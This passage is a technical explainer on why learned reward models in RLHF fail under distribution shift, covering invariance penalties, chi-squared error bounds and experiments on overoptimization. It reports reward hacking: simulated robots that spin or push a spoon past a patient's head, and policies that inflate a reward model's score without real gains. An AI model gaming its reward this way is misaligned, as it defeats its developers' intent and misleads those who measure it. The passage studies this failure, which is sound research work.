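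For example, suppose bullets and headings are the only unstable features, each measured relative to its average and with a variance of 1. In policy A's acceptable responses, bullet use averages 0.8 and heading use 0.2. In policy B's, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. Unacceptable responses have the same averages with a minus sign. Each feature alone predicts quality better for one policy than for the other, so the method would reject both. But for both policies, the sum of the two features averages 1 in acceptable responses and −1 in unacceptable ones. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same, and the method would accept the total amount of formatting as a stable feature. Adding a third policy, for which neither feature predicted quality, would show that the sum is unstable too.

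Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits were an easy case by this standard, with two training environments and one misleading feature. UltraFeedback's 17 models probably differ in far more than 17 ways. Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee also needed many environments, but it doesn't cover what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result is more discouraging, because in their model too few environments make the wrong solution the best one. When the unstable features are predictive enough, a solution that uses only those features can even make fewer training errors than the truly invariant predictor.

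### Far from the training policies

Rosenfeld and colleagues also studied the case where the observed data are a nonlinear function of the features, which is closer to a real reward model. Picture each training policy's responses as a cloud in the space of unstable features. The researchers construct a predictor that uses only stable features inside the clouds. Everywhere else, it uses all the features, as pooled training would. With $d$ unstable features, the share of training responses outside the clouds is at most

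$$e^{-d \min(\epsilon - 1,\, (\epsilon - 1)^2)/8}$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the clouds. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. In practice, no training set would contain a response that distinguishes this predictor from a truly invariant one, and the penalty is almost zero.

On a policy far from all the clouds, however, the predictor behaves like one trained on pooled data. With 17 training policies and the same $d$ and $\epsilon$, this holds for 99.9% of responses if the new policy's average is a little over four times as far from each training policy's average as a typical response is from its own policy's average. If the unstable features point strongly in the wrong direction on the new policy, the error rate can exceed 97%. Similar results hold for penalties on unequal losses.

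The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the training objective hardly penalizes it. It doesn't prove that gradient descent would find it, and networks may well learn a simpler rule instead, one that holds both inside and outside the clouds.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that invariance offers no real improvement in this setting, because pooled training should already work near the training environments and an apparently invariant predictor may fail far from them. The claim about pooled training is too optimistic for reinforcement learning, because a policy can stay close to the training data on average and still produce a few overrated responses much more often, as the example with 100 samples shows.

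### When a low loss hides the shortcut

The practical version of invariant risk minimization, which checks whether a different scale would suit any environment better, has another weakness. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that a low training loss is enough to make its penalty small. If the losses in all environments add up to at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each of them is at most

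$$2L\delta$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the scale.

If a reward model orders every training pair correctly with a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 and the squared gradient is 0.072. With margins of 5, the loss falls to 0.007 and the squared gradient to 0.001. These values are the same whether the margins come from correctness or from bullet points in the responses. The penalty is therefore least useful when a shortcut works for all the training policies, or when the network is large enough to memorize its training pairs.

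To avoid overfitting, developers have usually trained reward models for a single pass through the data, which should limit memorization. *RewardBench 2* reports that a second pass sometimes improves accuracy, so developers who want to use this penalty may face a trade-off.

Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring each example's gradient before averaging, and putting extra weight on the environment with the largest average. This simulates an environment more extreme than any in the data. The method did better than earlier variants of invariant risk minimization on synthetic data and four image datasets.

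The new penalty may work less well with preference labels because they are noisy. In the earlier example with margins of 2 and 88% of pairs in the right order, the original penalty is zero, but the average of the squared gradients is 0.42, so the new penalty would push the scores closer together for no good reason. Exaggerating the differences between existing policies also can't supply responses that none of them generates.

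### An error bound that grows with the shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give an upper limit on how far a reward model can misjudge an optimized policy on average. Let $D$ be the distribution of the reward model's training data, which may mix several policies, and let $\pi$ be the current policy's distribution of prompts and responses. With $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $r^*$ for the true one,

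$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, D)} \;\cdot\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

The second factor is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution. The first measures the shift through the chi-squared divergence, which satisfies

$$1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, D) = \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(x, y)}{D(x, y)}\right)^2\right]$$

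The bound follows from rewriting the average error under $\pi$ as an average under $D$, weighted by $\pi/D$, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound requires that $D$ give some probability to every response $\pi$ can generate and that the divergence be finite. Developers also can't compute the second factor from preference labels, because the labels don't contain the true reward itself.

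The first factor can grow quickly. When reinforcement learning raises a response's frequency from 1% to 36%, as in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 3.7. If the frequency rises to 97% instead, the factor is 9.7. If a response goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, the factor is about 10, although the KL divergence is only 0.08. A KL penalty can therefore keep the KL divergence small while the bound becomes almost useless.

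The bound covers the worst case, in which the errors are largest exactly where the policy moves. For the best of $n$ responses, $1 + \chi^2$ equals $n^2/(2n - 1)$, so the factor, its square root, is 7.1 for $n = 100$. In the example with an error of 0.5, the bound allows an average error of 3.5, about six times the actual 0.56. A large value therefore means only that the reward model could fail.

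An invariance penalty doesn't directly reduce either factor. It usually raises the error on the training distribution somewhat, because it keeps the reward model from using features that help there. The divergence depends only on the policy and the data, so training on responses from more policies can reduce it without any penalty. For example, if one seventeenth of the data came from a policy just like the final one, the first factor would be at most $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.1.

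Invariance could help by making part of the shift irrelevant. If the score and the true reward both depend only on the features $\varphi$, the same proof works with the distributions of the features, and

$$\chi^2(\pi_\varphi \,\|\, D_\varphi) \le \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, D)$$

In the earlier example, reinforcement learning raised policy B's bullet use from 10% to 77%. The shift gives a factor of 2.4 when measured on bullets. The factor is 1 for a reward model that uses only correctness, because policy B's correctness did not change.

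This argument assumes that $\varphi$ contains everything readers care about. If readers prefer bullets in recipes, a reward model that ignores bullets makes errors that the second version of the bound doesn't cover. Invariance also doesn't remove the effect of a real improvement in quality. If the policy becomes correct 90% of the time instead of 40%, the bound still includes a factor of 1.4, even for a reward model based only on correctness.

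### Rewards that test well and fail under optimization

Experiments with simulated robots show how little test accuracy can say about an optimized policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of robot behaviour in each of three tasks. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward that had produced the labels:

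| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the failing policies than to the successful ones, so the failures came from errors in the rewards, not from poor optimization.

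The failures have different causes, and invariance would address only some of them. In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to the patient's mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training examples, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative behind the mouth. Optimization then moved the spoon towards and even past the patient's head. The training examples came from an expert policy with different amounts of added noise, and a developer could treat each noise level as an environment. But if the robot almost always stays in front of the patient, the signed distance works at every noise level, so an invariance penalty would not discourage the reward model from relying on it.

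In the reaching task, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which did not affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed these inputs, the policy performed far better and stayed much closer to the reward model's training distribution, although the reward model's test accuracy rose only slightly. Invariance is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but the researchers removed the inputs by hand because they knew the true reward. A penalty could have reduced the model's reliance on these inputs only if their relationship to the labels had varied across the noise levels.

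### A fixed judge that stayed accurate

A recent experiment had a better outcome. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter language model as a judge. Without access to the reference answer, the judge reports the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They adjusted these probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze the judge.

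The policy, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps on the judge's probabilities. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the reference answers gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

The researchers also recorded whether each of the 25,600 training answers was correct, so they could track the judge's errors as the policy changed. The judge's average probability stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. The policy began to write longer answers, but it did the same when trained on the reference answers, so the added length was probably not an exploit.

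The judge did less well in a second experiment, which used only the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Label shift would produce this overconfidence, because 36% of the answers in the calibration data were correct. It would also make the judge slightly too cautious on the full set of problems, as it was, because the policy could solve most of those at least half the time. The judge still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time. The policy improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the reference answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

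The experiment shows that a fixed reward can stay accurate when the policy changes, even without an invariance penalty. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but read its probabilities in the usual way, was less accurate but also fairly stable. The conditions were favourable, though, because the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, the training was short, and the question had an objective answer. The same judge was less reliable on code. Only 74% of the programs to which it gave a probability above 0.9 were correct, so a policy trained on such scores would have more errors to exploit.

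### How the reward model's usefulness depends on the policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on a policy missing from its training data. They used UltraFeedback's prompts and let a gold reward model label all pairs. For some share of the prompts, they replaced UltraFeedback's responses with pairs written by the policy they were about to train, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters:

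| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses was 17.5 points less accurate on the new policy. Most of this drop occurs because two responses by the same small model are hard to rank. Even training entirely on the policy's own pairs gave only 66.0% accuracy. Better generalization could recover about 7 points, and an invariance penalty would have to do so without using the new policy's responses. Training on a mixture closes nearly all of this gap, but needs labels for some of those responses. The figures also describe the policy before reinforcement learning, so they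 leave out the effect of selection.

The last column of the table measures something that accuracy misses. Reward variance is the spread of a reward model's scores over one policy's responses to a prompt, after the researchers have put all reward models on the same scale. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r_\theta(x, y) - r_\theta(x, y'))^2\big]$$

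If a policy's likely responses all receive nearly the same score, training improves the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of those scores. To test this, they compressed the gold model's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The compressed model ranked every pair correctly, but policies trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on much less accurate reward models. In the first two passes through the prompts, one learned reward model worked better than the original gold model. With longer training, gains from the learned model level off sooner and may reverse as the policy exploits that model's errors.

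So no single reward model is best for every policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to response $y_1$, another only to response $y_2$, and both responses are good. A policy that sometimes writes $y_1$ but almost never $y_2$ learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. When Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, the most useful reward model varied with the starting policy. One of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy but ranked responses poorly, so training with it raised its own score the most without a matching gain in true quality.

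This is consistent with the case for invariance, because a reward can mean the same thing for every policy and still be more informative for some of them. The correctness reward satisfies the same-optimal-head requirement, yet its variance is 0.25 for a policy that is right half the time and 0.0099 for one that is right 99% of the time, because nearly all of the second policy's responses get the same score. Invariance can make those scores trustworthy, but it can't make the responses differ more, so by the theorem the minimum training time is nearly three times as long for the second policy.

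Policy size seems to matter less for overoptimization. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

The model from which developers build the reward model appears to matter more. *RewardBench 2* reports 17 PPO runs that all started from one policy, a fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also let each reward model choose the best of 16 responses by the same policy. Leaving out three deliberately poor reward models, the results fall into three groups:

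| Reward model built from | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (nine models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3, trained on different prompts (two) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (three) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing between the starting policy's responses but some of the worst for reinforcement learning. All three used the same preference data as some Tülu-based models, and both families come from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the gap.

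One possible explanation is that PPO favours responses that the reward models mistakenly overrate. Choosing the best of 16 responses moves the policy a KL distance of only 1.8, while PPO can move it much further, to responses on which the Llama-based models may make worse mistakes. Low reward variance could also slow training, or a preference for Llama's phrasing could pull the policy towards a style that doesn't suit it. An invariance penalty might remove that preference, but it wouldn't raise the reward variance, and it would correct the mistakes only if they already differed among the training policies.
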